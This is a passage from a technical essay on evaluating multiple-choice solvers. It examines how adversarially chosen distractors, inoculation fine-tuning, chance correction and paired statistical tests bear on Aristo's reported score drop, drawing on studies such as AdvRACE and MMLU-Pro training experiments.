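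When several models vote on which questions to keep, the penalty arises because a model's correct answers count towards removing a question. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) gives the example of four models and a rule that keeps a question only if fewer than half of them answer it correctly. One model's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three is right. The question is then removed if that model answers correctly and kept if it answers wrongly. On every question that its vote decides, the model can therefore lose a point but never gain one, as long as the same answers are used for voting and scoring.

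Li found that the penalty can extend beyond those answers. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, it also applied to the voting models' answers when the prompt had a different format. Filling half of the panel with related models also put their non-voting relatives at a modest disadvantage. A new version of a model therefore still faces some of the bias against the old one.

Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*. They edited 285 questions from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on 57 subjects, to make one particular model fail. The edits changed a few words in the question or the instructions, but not the answer options. A search program tried replacement words, guided by the target model's probabilities. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost.

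| Target of the edits | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | **12** | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 8 | **22** | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 5 | **16** |

Each model lost most when it was the target. The average loss was 16.7 points for targets and 6.5 for the other models. Each model was the target once and one of the other models twice, so this difference isn't due to one model being more fragile than the rest. Targeting also changed the ranking: Qwen2-7B started in first place with 74%, but edits aimed at it lowered its score to 52%, below Llama's 60%.

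Dubrovsky and colleagues then made the search accept only edits that left the other two models' answers correct. When the search targeted Mistral-7B, that model lost 13 points, while Qwen2-7B lost none and Llama-3.1-8B gained 2. The size of these effects may not carry over to added distractors, since changing the words of a question can also change its meaning. But the experiment shows that a search can find weaknesses specific to one model, even among models with similar abilities.

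Other evidence suggests that the bias comes mostly from selecting distractors by a model's errors, and much less from having a related model write them. A Qwen model wrote the machine-written distractors in *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, yet they attracted almost the same share of wrong answers from Qwen models (79.0%) as from other models (77.1%). Even selection by a model's own errors doesn't always have a large effect. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained models on two-option questions, choosing the single distractor according to the mistakes of one model or another. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.2% after training with distractors chosen using its own mistakes, and 52.3% with those chosen using Qwen2-7B's. For Qwen2-7B, the corresponding difference was only 0.04 points. This experiment measures how useful the distractors are for training, so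 it is only indirect evidence about how far they lower a test score.

Some developers of such tests have acknowledged the problem. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) presents a set of reasoning tasks that were made harder by checking them against certain reference models. It warns that a fair comparison between those models and others may not be possible, though it expects newer versions of the reference models to solve this. Phang and colleagues go further and advise against measuring the difficulty of questions with the same model that selected them.

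Aristo's test chose wrong answers using the solver's own ratings, which are the best guide to that solver's blind spots, and finding those was the test's purpose. The resulting bias becomes a problem when the fall of over 40 points is used to compare AristoRoBERTa with other solvers or to judge how hard the new questions are in general. Solvers could be compared by having each one score the same full pool of 104 options. To judge the questions' general difficulty, the test could have used AristoBERT to choose the distractors for AristoRoBERTa, and vice versa.

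## Retraining the solver on the longer questions

The fall of over 40 points came before AristoRoBERTa had been trained on any questions with added distractors, so some of it may reflect unfamiliarity with the format. Clark and colleagues trained the solver further on 8-way questions and tested it again. It scored 59.5% on the 8-way test questions, about 10 points below its 69.1% on the original ones. The solver had regained at least 30 of the lost points, but this is evidence about its grasp of science only if the extra training taught it some science, or how to use the science it had already learned.

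### What inoculation can show

Clark and colleagues call this step inoculation. They train the solver further on some examples from a harder test to learn why it failed that test. Liu, Schwartz and Smith proposed the method in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) because a low score on a hard test may mean either that the model cannot do the task or that its training data left something out.

1. Train a model on the original data and measure its score on two test sets, the original one and the harder one.
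2. Continue the training on a small number of examples from the harder set (at most 1,000 in these experiments). Stop when the score on a separate batch of original examples no longer improves.
3. Measure both test scores again.

Most of the experiments used natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Other researchers had already made harder versions of a large set of these sentence pairs.

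If retraining closes the gap between the two scores without lowering the original score, the original training data probably lacked variety. One harder set adds "and true is true" to the second sentence, which confuses models without changing the sentence's meaning. Retraining on a hundred examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the original training data, closed over 90% of the gap for one of the two models tested.

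If neither score moves much, the weakness is probably in the model. This happened with misspelled words, where neither model recovered much and a version that also read each word letter by letter did no better.

A fall in the original score means that the harder set contradicts the original one in some way. On a set meant to test reasoning about numbers, training on 100 examples closed the whole gap for one model, but its original score fell substantially. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model had learned arithmetic from so few examples, and they found three simple rules that give the correct answer for 82% of the set. For instance, when the second sentence contains "more than" or "less than", the official answer is "neither" 95% of the time. A model that learns this rule does well on the number questions but badly on others.

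Even if retraining closes the gap without lowering the score on the original test, the model may have learned only the patterns of one particular dataset rather than the skill, as Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Diversify Your Datasets*. They fine-tuned BERT on number comparisons and found that it failed to apply what it had learned to other ranges of numbers. They recommend testing an inoculated model on examples that target the same skill but differ from the training examples in some controlled way.

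### Aristo's drop compares two different solvers

Retraining Aristo closed most of the gap, but Clark and colleagues don't report how the retrained solver scored on the original questions. The 69.1% is the original solver's score on the original questions, and the 59.5% is the retrained solver's score on the longer ones. The 10-point difference therefore reflects both the added options and any change retraining made to the solver's performance on ordinary exam questions.

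Separate scoring puts a limit on the missing number. Adding options can never raise the accuracy of a fixed solver, so the retrained solver must get at least 59.5% on the original questions. Beyond that, very different results are possible:

| Retrained solver on the original questions (hypothetical) | Change due to retraining | Fall due to the added options |
|---|---|---|
| 59.5% | −9.6 points | 0 points |
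| 67.0% | −2.1 points | 7.5 points |
| 69.1% | 0 points | 9.6 points |
| 72.0% | +2.9 points | 12.5 points |

In the top row, the added options no longer affect the solver's score, but the solver has become much worse at its original task. In the bottom row, the solver has improved on the exam and is more sensitive to added options than the published drop suggests.

The best available guide is *What Does My QA Model Know?* (Richardson and Sabharwal, 2019), by two of Aristo's developers. They define the inoculation cost as the drop in performance on the original task after inoculation. Their solver also used RoBERTa, fine-tuned first on the Chinese schools' English exams and then on science questions. They retrained it on up to 3,000 five-option questions about word meanings, such as which of several words names a type of arrival. Its score on science questions then fell by 0.7 to 2.2 points.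 An older kind of network, without RoBERTa's pre-training, lost 5.1 to 7.1 points.

If Aristo's solver lost as little as Richardson and Sabharwal's did, the added options lower its score by roughly 7 to 9 points. But Richardson and Sabharwal chose the training settings that gave the best average over the old and new tasks, and Clark and colleagues don't mention doing this. Inoculation can also make a model worse without fixing its failures, as Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) found in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* with a RoBERTa model that answers questions about tables.

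Aristo may also have been retrained on a large number of questions. Clark and colleagues don't say how many 8-way questions they used, but the collection has 4,035 training questions. If they extended all of these, the retraining set was almost half the size of the solver's original science training set, which had just under 9,000 questions. Liu and colleagues could argue that 100 examples are too few to teach much that is new, but that argument doesn't work for thousands.

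### Getting used to the number of options

Retraining could help simply because the solver gets used to the new format, and this does happen with models that read all the options together. Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions, and set 1,413 aside for testing. They made versions with two, four, six and eight options by removing distractors at random. In training, a model wrote out its reasoning, chose an option, and received a reward if the choice was correct.

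| Options in training | Llama-3.1-8B tested on 2 | Llama-3.1-8B tested on 10 | Qwen2-7B tested on 2 | Qwen2-7B tested on 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 52.4% | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 58.6% | 68.7% | 50.1% |

Training on ten options instead of two raised Llama's score on ten-option questions by 6.2 points, but it lowered both Llama's and Qwen's scores on two-option questions. Llama did best on every test when it had trained on the same number of options, and Qwen came close to this pattern. A larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, also did better when training and test questions had the same number of options.

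Part of the cause is that both models chose A and B far too often after training on two-option questions. Guo and colleagues measured this by spreading the right answers evenly over the letters A to J and counting how often the models chose each letter. Padding the two-option training questions with eight distractors that the model generated itself raised Llama's ten-option score to 56.1%, recovering more than half of the difference.

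AristoRoBERTa can't have this problem, because it scores one option at a time and its input includes neither the letters nor the number of options. Familiarity with the format should therefore explain much less of its recovery. It might still have had to adapt to the altered search, which used the question alone. Clark and colleagues don't say whether the solver had already trained on sentences found this way. If it hadn't, some of the 30 points may have come from learning to use them.

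### Learning to spot the added options

A solver can also recover by learning what added distractors look like. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct evidence. It uses AdvRACE, a set of reading exams made by altering RACE, the English exams that Aristo's solver learned from first. Each question comes with a passage, and the solvers score each option separately, as AristoRoBERTa does.

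Two versions of the 4,934 test questions replace all three wrong options. For extracted distractors, Si and colleagues inserted the right answer into passages and trained a model to find it. They then ran the model on the test passages with nothing inserted, so it picked phrases that looked like answers. From its top 20 phrases, they chose three that shared few words with each other or with the right answer. For generated distractors, they trained a language model on human-written wrong options, used it to write 50 candidates from the passage and question, and kept three that differed enough from one another.

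Two other versions don't change the options. One adds misleading sentences to the passage, each made from an altered form of the question and one of its wrong options. The other swaps neighbouring letters in important words.

| Version | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ALBERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5% | 83.7% | 79.9% | 86.0% | 100% |
| Extracted distractors | 32.9% | 48.8% | 44.0% | 52.0% | 95.9% |
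| Generated distractors | 56.3% | 68.9% | 64.7% | 70.9% | 93.9% |
| Misleading sentences | 25.5% | 62.3% | 54.1% | 69.2% | 89.8% |
| Swapped letters | 48.8% | 69.4% | 63.4% | 73.0% | 94.0% |

The human scores come from professional annotators who answered 50 questions from each version and could mark a question as unanswerable. They accepted 98% to 100% of the questions as answerable. But the samples are small, and with one bad question in 50, the true share of bad questions could be as high as 10%. Some published examples also look doubtful. For a question about what patients with rare diseases can do by using social networking, the official answer is "get emotional comfort", but the extracting model picked "find other people online" as a distractor, which the passage also supports. Correct options marked as wrong may explain some of the fall with extracted distractors, but hardly all of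 the 34 to 36 points that each model lost.

Si and colleagues then retrained RoBERTa on the original training questions plus altered copies of a random quarter of them, changed in the same way as the test questions. Separately, they trained and tested RoBERTa on the options alone, without the passage or question. Random guessing would score 25% on this test.

| Test questions | Before retraining | Retrained with extracted distractors | Retrained with generated distractors | Options only |
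|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 80.0% | 81.1% | 39.8% |
| Extracted distractors | 48.8% | 89.4% | 60.3% | 73.8% |
| Generated distractors | 68.9% | 73.3% | 86.5% | 83.7% |

Retraining raised the solver's score with extracted distractors by over 40 points and lowered its score on the original questions by under 4. But the retrained solver did better on the supposedly harder questions (89.4%) than on the originals (80.0%), which suggests that they had become easy in some other way.

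With generated distractors, a solver that saw only the answer options got 83.7%, less than 3 points below the retrained solver, which also saw the passage and the question. People wrote the right answers and a machine wrote all the wrong ones, so a solver can usually find the right answer by recognising the machine's style. The retrained solver therefore had little need to read the passage, though this doesn't prove that it ignored it. Si and colleagues conclude that this kind of training largely exploits accidental patterns in the data and is not a reliable defence.

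Si and colleagues found a solver relying on a pattern in the version with misleading sentences. After retraining, RoBERTa's score on that version rose from 62.3% to 88.0%. They then inserted a sentence that combined the question with the correct answer, which should make the question easier. The original solver scored 95.8% on these questions, but the retrained one scored 19.7%, which is below chance, apparently because it had learned to reject whichever option the inserted sentence supported.

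A similar problem affected one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, in which a misleading sentence always came at the end of a passage. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, repeated the experiment with another model, which they also tested on passages with the sentences shuffled. Inoculation raised the score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, by 10.3 points on the unshuffled passages but by only 4.9 on the shuffled ones, so about half the gain seems to have depended on the misleading sentence's position. They don't mention removing the 700 training examples from the 1,787 test examples, so both gains may be too high.

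Aristo's borrowed distractors lack the style of machine-written text, so they should be much harder to spot than AdvRACE's. The solver can still use two cues. One is repetition, because the solver can learn to distrust an answer that repeatedly appears as a distractor. When the training and test answers come from separate pools, this helps on the test only if the same answer is in both.

The second cue is that an option fits the question poorly, as "add heat" does in the question about the condition of the air. Before retraining, the solver may have had little practice at rejecting such options, because examiners rarely write them. It could have regained many points by learning a rough check of grammar and topic. A pupil would reasonably use the same check, but it isn't knowledge of science.

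### Learning to tell answers apart

Retraining may also have taught the solver to distinguish right from wrong answers better, or to make better use of knowledge it already had. Richardson and Sabharwal found signs of the second effect. On one type of question about categories, 100 practice examples raised their RoBERTa solver's accuracy from 59% to 77%. Because so few examples can't contain the facts needed for thousands of test questions, the researchers take the gain as strong evidence that the solver already knew much of the material.

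Speed alone is weak evidence, since models learned the three rules for the number questions just as fast. As a control, Richardson and Sabharwal tested a RoBERTa model that saw only the options. On the test questions that ask for a more specific type of something, it got 37.5%, with chance at 20%, while the fully retrained solver got 89.4%, so patterns in the options can't account for most of the solver's score. On questions that ask for a more general type, the options-only model got 57.3%, which makes the retrained solver's 87.7% harder to interpret. Even after retraining, accuracy remained lower when the distractors were close in meaning to the right answer.

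Some of the improvement in the AdvRACE results may also reflect real learning. Training with generated distractors raised the score with extracted ones by 11.5 points, compared with 40.6 points for training with extracted ones. Training with extracted distractors raised the score with generated ones by 4.4 points, compared with 17.6 points for training with generated ones. Roughly a quarter of the improvement therefore carried over to distractors from a different source. Si and colleagues think that the similar format of the two versions may explain this. If so, the solver learned even less about reading than that quarter suggests.

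Guo and colleagues also varied the strength of the single distractor in their two-option training, again testing the models on ten options. They measured a distractor's strength by having a model answer each question eight times and counting what share of its wrong answers went to that distractor. Llama scored 49.4% after training with the weakest distractors, 52.4% with random ones and 53.2% with the strongest. For Qwen2-7B, the figures were 39.9%, 46.7% and 47.0%. Weak distractors clearly lowered scores compared with random ones, while the strongest raised them only slightly. Models trained with weak distractors soon got many questions right every time and wrote shorter answers, probably because they could pick the right option without much reasoning.

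This led Guo and colleagues to a method for improving the distractors in stages, which they call Iterative Distractor Curation.

1. Measure the strength of the original distractors and keep those that fooled the model at least once.
2. Have a language model write new ones for the empty places, and keep those that also fool the model.
3. When all the places are full, replace the weakest distractor whenever a new one proves stronger.
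4. After seven rounds, use the version with the most working distractors. If several versions tie, take the one on which the model did worst.

They applied this to four-option medical questions. Averaged over five medical tests, Llama scored 51.9% after training on the improved questions and 49.5% after training on the original ones. For Qwen2-7B, the scores were 42.6% and 40.9%. Familiarity with the format can't explain these gains, since the improved questions have the same number of options as the originals. Training with strong distractors seems to teach something that carries over to other tests, though the effect is small.

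In 222 of 5,000 questions, the search for strong distractors produced at least one new option that meant the same as the correct answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". A language model caught these cases, but it was instructed to flag only options with an identical meaning, so it would have missed a different answer that was also correct.

### The old distractors may not be the hardest for the new solver

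Clark and colleagues used the original solver to choose the four distractors for each question, and they don't report repeating the search after retraining. Retraining changes all the scores, so the hardest candidates for the retrained solver may be among the 96 or so that the first search left out. The example below uses invented scores for the question about separating iron filings from pepper.

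| Option | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| magnet (correct) | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| iron nail (added) | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| iron oxide (added) | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| metal rod (added) | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| mineral (added) | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| hot plate (left in the pool) | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The first search added the four candidates that scored highest before retraining, and the solver chose one of them, the nail. Retraining lowered the scores of options that are merely associated with iron, so the solver now answers the 8-way question correctly. But the hot plate, fifth in the old ranking, now outscores the magnet. A new search would add it to the options, and the solver would get the question wrong again.

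Before retraining, the solver's 8-way score equalled its score with all 104 options, because the four distractors included its highest-rated candidate. This is no longer guaranteed for the retrained solver, whose score with all 104 options can be at most the published 59.5%. The same limit applies to its score on 8-way questions if a new search chooses distractors from the same pools and the retrieved sentences stay the same. The score after such a search could be well below 59.5%.

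Clark and colleagues' results don't show how large this effect is, but retraining can quickly make distractors less effective. When Khot and colleagues collected the questions for QASC, the people who wrote them could see whether each distractor fooled a BERT solver. The solver got only 38.7% of the resulting four-option questions right. After fine-tuning on some of them, it got 63.3% on others of the same kind, and 86.4% with better retrieved sentences. The adversarial distractors, chosen with retrained solvers, then lowered the score to 72.9%. In the repeated filtering used to build HellaSwag, BERT-Large fell below 30% even though it was retrained in every round. A solver that recovers after one round of retraining may therefore still be fooled by distractors from a second search.

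Even the staged method of Guo and colleagues doesn't check for this, because its search for distractors ends before training begins and is never repeated on the trained model.

### The controls to run

The table below sets out the scores that would show what retraining taught the solver. It assumes that the first fall started from 69.1%.

| Solver | Original questions | 8-way, random distractors | 8-way, old adversarial distractors | 8-way, freshly chosen distractors |
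|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 69.1% | not reported | below 30% | same as with the old ones |
| After training on random 8-way questions | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| After training on adversarial 8-way questions | not reported | not reported | 59.5% | not reported, at most 59.5% |

The easiest missing result to obtain is the retrained solver's score on the original questions, because it requires no new training or distractors. This score would separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the added options. If retraining turned out to lower the score a lot, the researchers could mix ordinary science questions into the retraining. Richardson and Sabharwal mixed in one or two science questions for every new one, which reduced the loss in performance for their RoBERTa solver.

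A copy of the original solver could be given the same amount of training on random 8-way questions, which use four distractors drawn at random from each pool. It would adapt to the altered search and to borrowed answers in general, without seeing distractors chosen to fool it. If it then scored close to 59.5% on the adversarial questions, most of the recovery would come from that general adaptation. If it stayed near 30%, the recovery must have required training on the hard distractors themselves.

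An answer-only test on the new questions would show whether a solver can identify the added options as wrong from the options alone. Clark and colleagues ran such a test only on the original questions. On the 8-way questions, a solver that only recognised what right answers look like would score at most 20%. A score well above 20% would mean that the solver can tell the correct answer from the borrowed ones without reading the question, for example because the same distractors recur.

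The answer-only test needs a strong model, because in Richardson and Sabharwal's experiments RoBERTa found patterns in the options that a simpler network missed. Khot and colleagues tried only a simple answer-only method on QASC, which picks the option least like the others. It scored 18.0%, but RoBERTa might have found more patterns. The test also can't show whether a solver rules out options that fit the question poorly, since the solver has to see the question to notice that "add heat" doesn't suit it. Distractors matched to the question by grammar and topic would test for that.

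The fresh search is the most informative control and takes little work. The retrained solver would score every candidate for the test questions. People would check its new top four for right answers, and these would then replace the old distractors. If accuracy stays near 59.5%, the retrained solver can reject almost any borrowed answer in the pool on the questions it gets right. If accuracy drops back towards 30%, retraining mostly taught the solver to avoid the distractors found by the first search and others like them.

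## Calculating the drop and how much of it is chance

The drop of about 10 points after retraining is an average of very different results. AristoRoBERTa lost 2.5 points on the Grade 8 exams, which gave Aristo its best-known score, and 17.3 points on the Grade 12 exams.

### The scores on each set of questions

Clark and colleagues report these scores for the original solver on the 4-way questions and the retrained solver on the 8-way ones:

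| Test questions | Number | 4-way | 8-way | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 exams | 109 | 87.1% | 76.1% | 11.0 | 12.6% |
| Grade 8 exams | 119 | 78.9% | 76.4% | 2.5 | 3.2% |
| Grade 12 exams | 632 | 75.3% | 58.0% | 17.3 | 23.0% |
| ARC Easy Set | 2,376 | 74.1% | 65.7% | 8.4 | 11.3% |
| ARC Challenge Set | 1,172 | 55.5% | 47.7% | 7.8 | 14.1% |
| All | 4,180 | 69.1% | 59.5% | 9.6 | 13.9% |

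The Grade 4 and Grade 8 questions are also part of ARC, so the total counts them only once.

The absolute drop is one score minus the other, here 9.6 percentage points, or about 400 fewer right answers. The relative drop is that difference divided by the starting score. Clark and colleagues give it as 13.8%, slightly less than the printed scores imply, apparently because they cut off decimals instead of rounding (they print 94 right answers out of 119, which is 78.99%, as 78.9%). Their later magazine article describes the drop as about 10%, which is correct only if it means percentage points.

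The number of points lost and the share of right answers lost can rank question sets differently. The Challenge Set lost fewer points than the Easy Set but a larger share of its right answers.

The starting scores are well below Aristo's main results. On the Grade 8 exams, AristoRoBERTa scored 78.9% here, compared with 88.2% in the main results. One reason is that this test used a single model instead of the usual two. The other is that the search was altered. Without the word "magnet" in the query, it is less likely to find a sentence about magnets, and the solver depends heavily on what the search finds. Clark and colleagues examined 30 of the solver's wrong answers from the development questions and found that in 17, no retrieved sentence supported the right answer, even with the normal search.

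On the Grade 8 exams, these two changes reduced the solver's right answers from 105 to 94, and the added options and retraining together reduced them by three more. Comparing the 8-way score of 76.4% with the full system's 91.6% therefore overstates the effect of the added options, because most of that difference has other causes.

### Allowing for lucky guesses

Going from four options to eight halves the chance of guessing correctly, so a solver's score can fall even if it can answer just as many questions without guessing and none of the new options is especially misleading.

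A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose the solver knows a share *k* of the answers and picks at random on all the other questions. With *n* options, its accuracy *a* is

*a = k + (1 − k)/n*

Solving for *k* gives

*k = (a − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)*

This is the chance-corrected score, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for getting every answer right. Schools and universities have long used the same correction in another form, giving one point for each right answer and deducting 1/(*n* − 1) for each wrong one. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace that rule to a 1924 paper by Holzinger. The correction is still useful for testing language models when questions have different numbers of options, as in *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, and *MuseBench* (2026), a test on audiovisual arts.

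For all the Aristo questions together, the calculation has three steps.

1. With four options, the solver scored 69.1%, so *k* = (0.691 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.588. In the model, it knows 58.8% of the answers and guesses on 41.2% of the questions.
2. With eight options, it still knows 58.8% and now guesses right on an eighth of the rest. Its predicted score is 0.588 + 0.412/8, or about 64.0%.
3. The predicted fall from 69.1% to 64.0% is about 5.1 points. The solver actually scored 59.5%, a further 4.5 points lower.

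Fewer lucky guesses could therefore account for about 5.1 of the 9.6 points. The results differ greatly between the sets:

| Test questions | Chance-corrected 4-way score | Predicted 8-way score | Actual 8-way score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 exams | 0.828 | 85.0% | 76.1% | −8.9 |
| Grade 8 exams | 0.719 | 75.4% | 76.4% | +1.0 |
| Grade 12 exams | 0.671 | 71.2% | 58.0% | −13.2 |
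| ARC Easy Set | 0.655 | 69.8% | 65.7% | −4.1 |
| ARC Challenge Set | 0.407 | 48.1% | 47.7% | −0.4 |
| All | 0.588 | 64.0% | 59.5% | −4.5 |

The model predicts nearly all of the drop on the Challenge Set, where the solver was often wrong even before the new options were added and so had many lucky guesses that could turn into errors. On the Grade 8 exams, the solver did slightly better than the model predicted.

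Grade 12 is the clear exception. Its score fell by more than four times the predicted 4.1 points, possibly because of the subject. In describing their training data, Khot and colleagues link the Grade 12 exams to New York's Living Environment course, which is high-school biology. If Aristo's Grade 12 questions come from the same exams, so do the borrowed distractors, and a biology question gets four answers to other biology questions. These should be more tempting than answers drawn from all of science, and more of them may be right.

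### Solvers don't guess at random

The fairest check of the model uses added options that nobody chose to fool the solver. Khot and colleagues' random-option control on QASC comes close. Given scores of 78.2% and 86.4% with four options, the model predicts 74.6% and 84.1% with eight. The actual scores were 74.9% and 83.3%, both within a percentage point of the predictions.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that predicted no drop would have been off by only about 3 points, and sampling error alone can shift these scores by a point or two.

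The model also assumes, unrealistically, that a solver either knows an answer or guesses blindly. Kanzow and colleagues expect most people who take exams to have partial knowledge and make informed guesses. Suppose a solver knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and can narrow each of the others down to two options, so it scores 75% on average. The model predicts that adding four options will lower this to about 71%. But the solver will still average 75% if it can easily dismiss all the new options, and only 58% if it can't dismiss any and has to choose among six.

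For recent language models, the guessing model's predictions can be too high or too low. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) took four-option questions about long articles and grouped five questions on the same article. The language models had to match each question to one of the 20 options in a shared list. Five models averaged 75.8% on the original questions, from which the guessing model predicts 69.3% with 20 options, but they scored 59.6%. The researchers then replaced the 15 wrong options with right answers to questions about other articles. The list still had 20 options, but the average rose to 84.2%, higher than with the original four.

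That experiment replaced wrong options, while Aristo's test kept the originals, so the rise doesn't apply to Aristo's test. It does show that the models were not guessing blindly, because in the lists with the original wrong options, each model chose one of the question's own four options between 82% and 97% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random picks. A solver that can usually recognise which options belong to a question loses few lucky guesses when someone adds unrelated options.

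However, when the solver doesn't know the answer, options chosen to fool it may reduce its chance of being right to well below one in eight. In the extreme case, if it lost every lucky guess and kept only the answers it knew, it would score 58.8%, slightly below the actual 59.5%. The entire overall drop could therefore come from lost guesses, with the solver still getting right every question it knew.

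The same extreme assumption can't account for the Grade 12 result, because under it the solver would still score 67.1%, about 9 points above its actual score. Wrongly marked options or damage from retraining may explain some of this gap.

The estimate that the solver knows 58.8% of the answers is uncertain too. In Clark and colleagues' answer-only test on the original questions, AristoRoBERTa scored 38%, well above chance. If the full solver does equally well on questions it doesn't understand, it knows only about 50% of the answers. The 5.1 points are therefore the drop expected from blind guessing, and the true contribution of luck could be close to zero or nearly the whole drop.

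### How precise the scores are

Lucky guesses affect the score on any set of questions, but there is also luck in which questions the set contains. With another 119 Grade 8 questions of the same kind, AristoRoBERTa would probably have scored slightly differently. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for a score *s* on *n* independent questions (here *n* is the number of questions, not of options):

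*SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)*

The Grade 8 score of 78.9% has a standard error of √(0.789 × 0.211/119), or about 3.7 points. The drop of 2.5 points is smaller than that. It amounts to three questions, since the solver got 94 right before the new wrong answers were added and 91 after.

Researchers often turn a standard error into a 95% interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 times its value from the score, which here gives 71.7% to 86.3%. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true score 95% of the time, but on small tests they do so somewhat less often. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that they contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, gives 70.8% to 85.3% for the Grade 8 score. The shift is small compared with the width of either interval.

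A drop has two uncertain scores in it. If they came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

*√(SE₁² + SE₂²)*

For Grade 8 the standard error of the drop is about 5.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from a gain of 8 points to a loss of 13. The small published drop is therefore weak evidence that the solver can withstand added options on Grade 8 questions. For Grade 12 the interval is a loss of about 12 to 22 points. For all the questions together it is a loss of about 7.6 to 11.6 points, so the overall drop is much too large to be due to the choice of questions.

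These calculations treat the questions as independent, which may make the intervals too narrow. If the solver tends to overrate a borrowed answer that appears in dozens of questions, it may get many of them wrong for the same reason. In Miller's analysis of reading tests, where several questions share a passage, accounting for these groups tripled the standard error on one test but raised it by only 10% on another. Even if the standard error for Aristo were three times as large, the overall drop of 9.6 points would still be about three standard errors from zero.

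Retraining adds another source of variation, because random choices made during training can also change a model's answers (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Clark and colleagues report one 8-way score for each set, so readers can't tell how much a second retraining run would have changed that score.

### Comparing the answers question by question

Aristo's two scores come from the same 4,180 questions, with four more options added to each question in the second test. A hard question tends to be hard in both versions, so comparing Aristo's two answers to each question cancels out part of the luck in the choice of questions.

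A paired comparison can be considerably more precise. Wang gives the example of a programming test with 164 problems on which models score about 50%. If the analyst treats two models' scores as independent, the difference between them must be about 11 points to be statistically significant, but a paired comparison lowers that to about 8. Wang also found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. For Aristo's Grade 8 questions, that would reduce the standard error of the difference from 5.4 to about 3.7 points. The true figure may be lower, because the rule comes from comparing different models and Aristo's two solvers are versions of the same one.

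Calculating how much of the drop is chance requires knowing which questions the solver got right on each test, but Clark and colleagues report only totals. A drop of three questions could mean that retraining and the added options made the solver lose three right answers and gain none, or lose 28 and gain 25. Gains are possible because the solver was retrained between the two tests.

McNemar's test is a standard way to analyse such pairs. The following table is invented but has the right totals for Grade 8:

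| | Right with eight options | Wrong with eight options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with four options | 85 | 9 | 94 |
| Wrong with four options | 6 | 19 | 25 |
| Total | 91 | 28 | 119 |

The 104 questions with the same result both times say nothing about the direction of the change, so the test sets them aside. That leaves nine lost questions and six gained ones. If the changes made no difference to how well the solver does overall, a question whose result changed would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. With *L* losses and *G* gains, the test statistic is

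*(L − G)² / (L + G) = (9 − 6)² / (9 + 6) = 0.6*

A value above 3.84 would be significant at the usual 5% level, so 0.6 is far too small. Other versions of the test use the coin-toss probabilities directly. The strictest, the exact test, gives a *p*-value of 0.61. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against it because it too often misses real differences. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. It gives 0.45, meaning that nine losses and six gains would be unremarkable if only chance were at work.

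A few questions can be enough if nearly all the changes go the same way. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems where a new method fixes eight wrong answers and spoils one right answer. Even the exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.04.

The paired results for Aristo are missing, but the totals limit what they can be. The statistic is largest if the solver still missed every question it had missed before, and smallest if it got all of those questions right.

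| Exams | Right answers | Fewest possible changes | Statistic | Most possible changes | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 | 95 → 83 | 12 lost, 0 gained | 12.0 | 26 lost, 14 gained | 3.6 |
| Grade 8 | 94 → 91 | 3 lost, 0 gained | 3.0 | 28 lost, 25 gained | 0.2 |
| Grade 12 | 476 → 367 | 109 lost, 0 gained | 109.0 | 265 lost, 156 gained | 28.2 |

However the answers pair up, the Grade 12 drop is significant and the Grade 8 drop is not. Whether the Grade 4 drop is significant depends on results that Clark and colleagues did not publish. The second extreme is very unlikely, since the retrained solver would have to get every formerly wrong question right, so the Grade 4 drop is probably real too. For all 4,180 questions together, the statistic is above 50 even in the least favourable case.

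McNemar's test would not be suitable if the same unchanged solver took both versions. AristoRoBERTa's right answers could then become wrong, but its wrong answers could not become right, so comparing the changes to coin tosses would make no sense. A single lost question would prove that the added options can fool the solver, and it would remain only to estimate how often they do.

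## How people's scores change when wrong options are added

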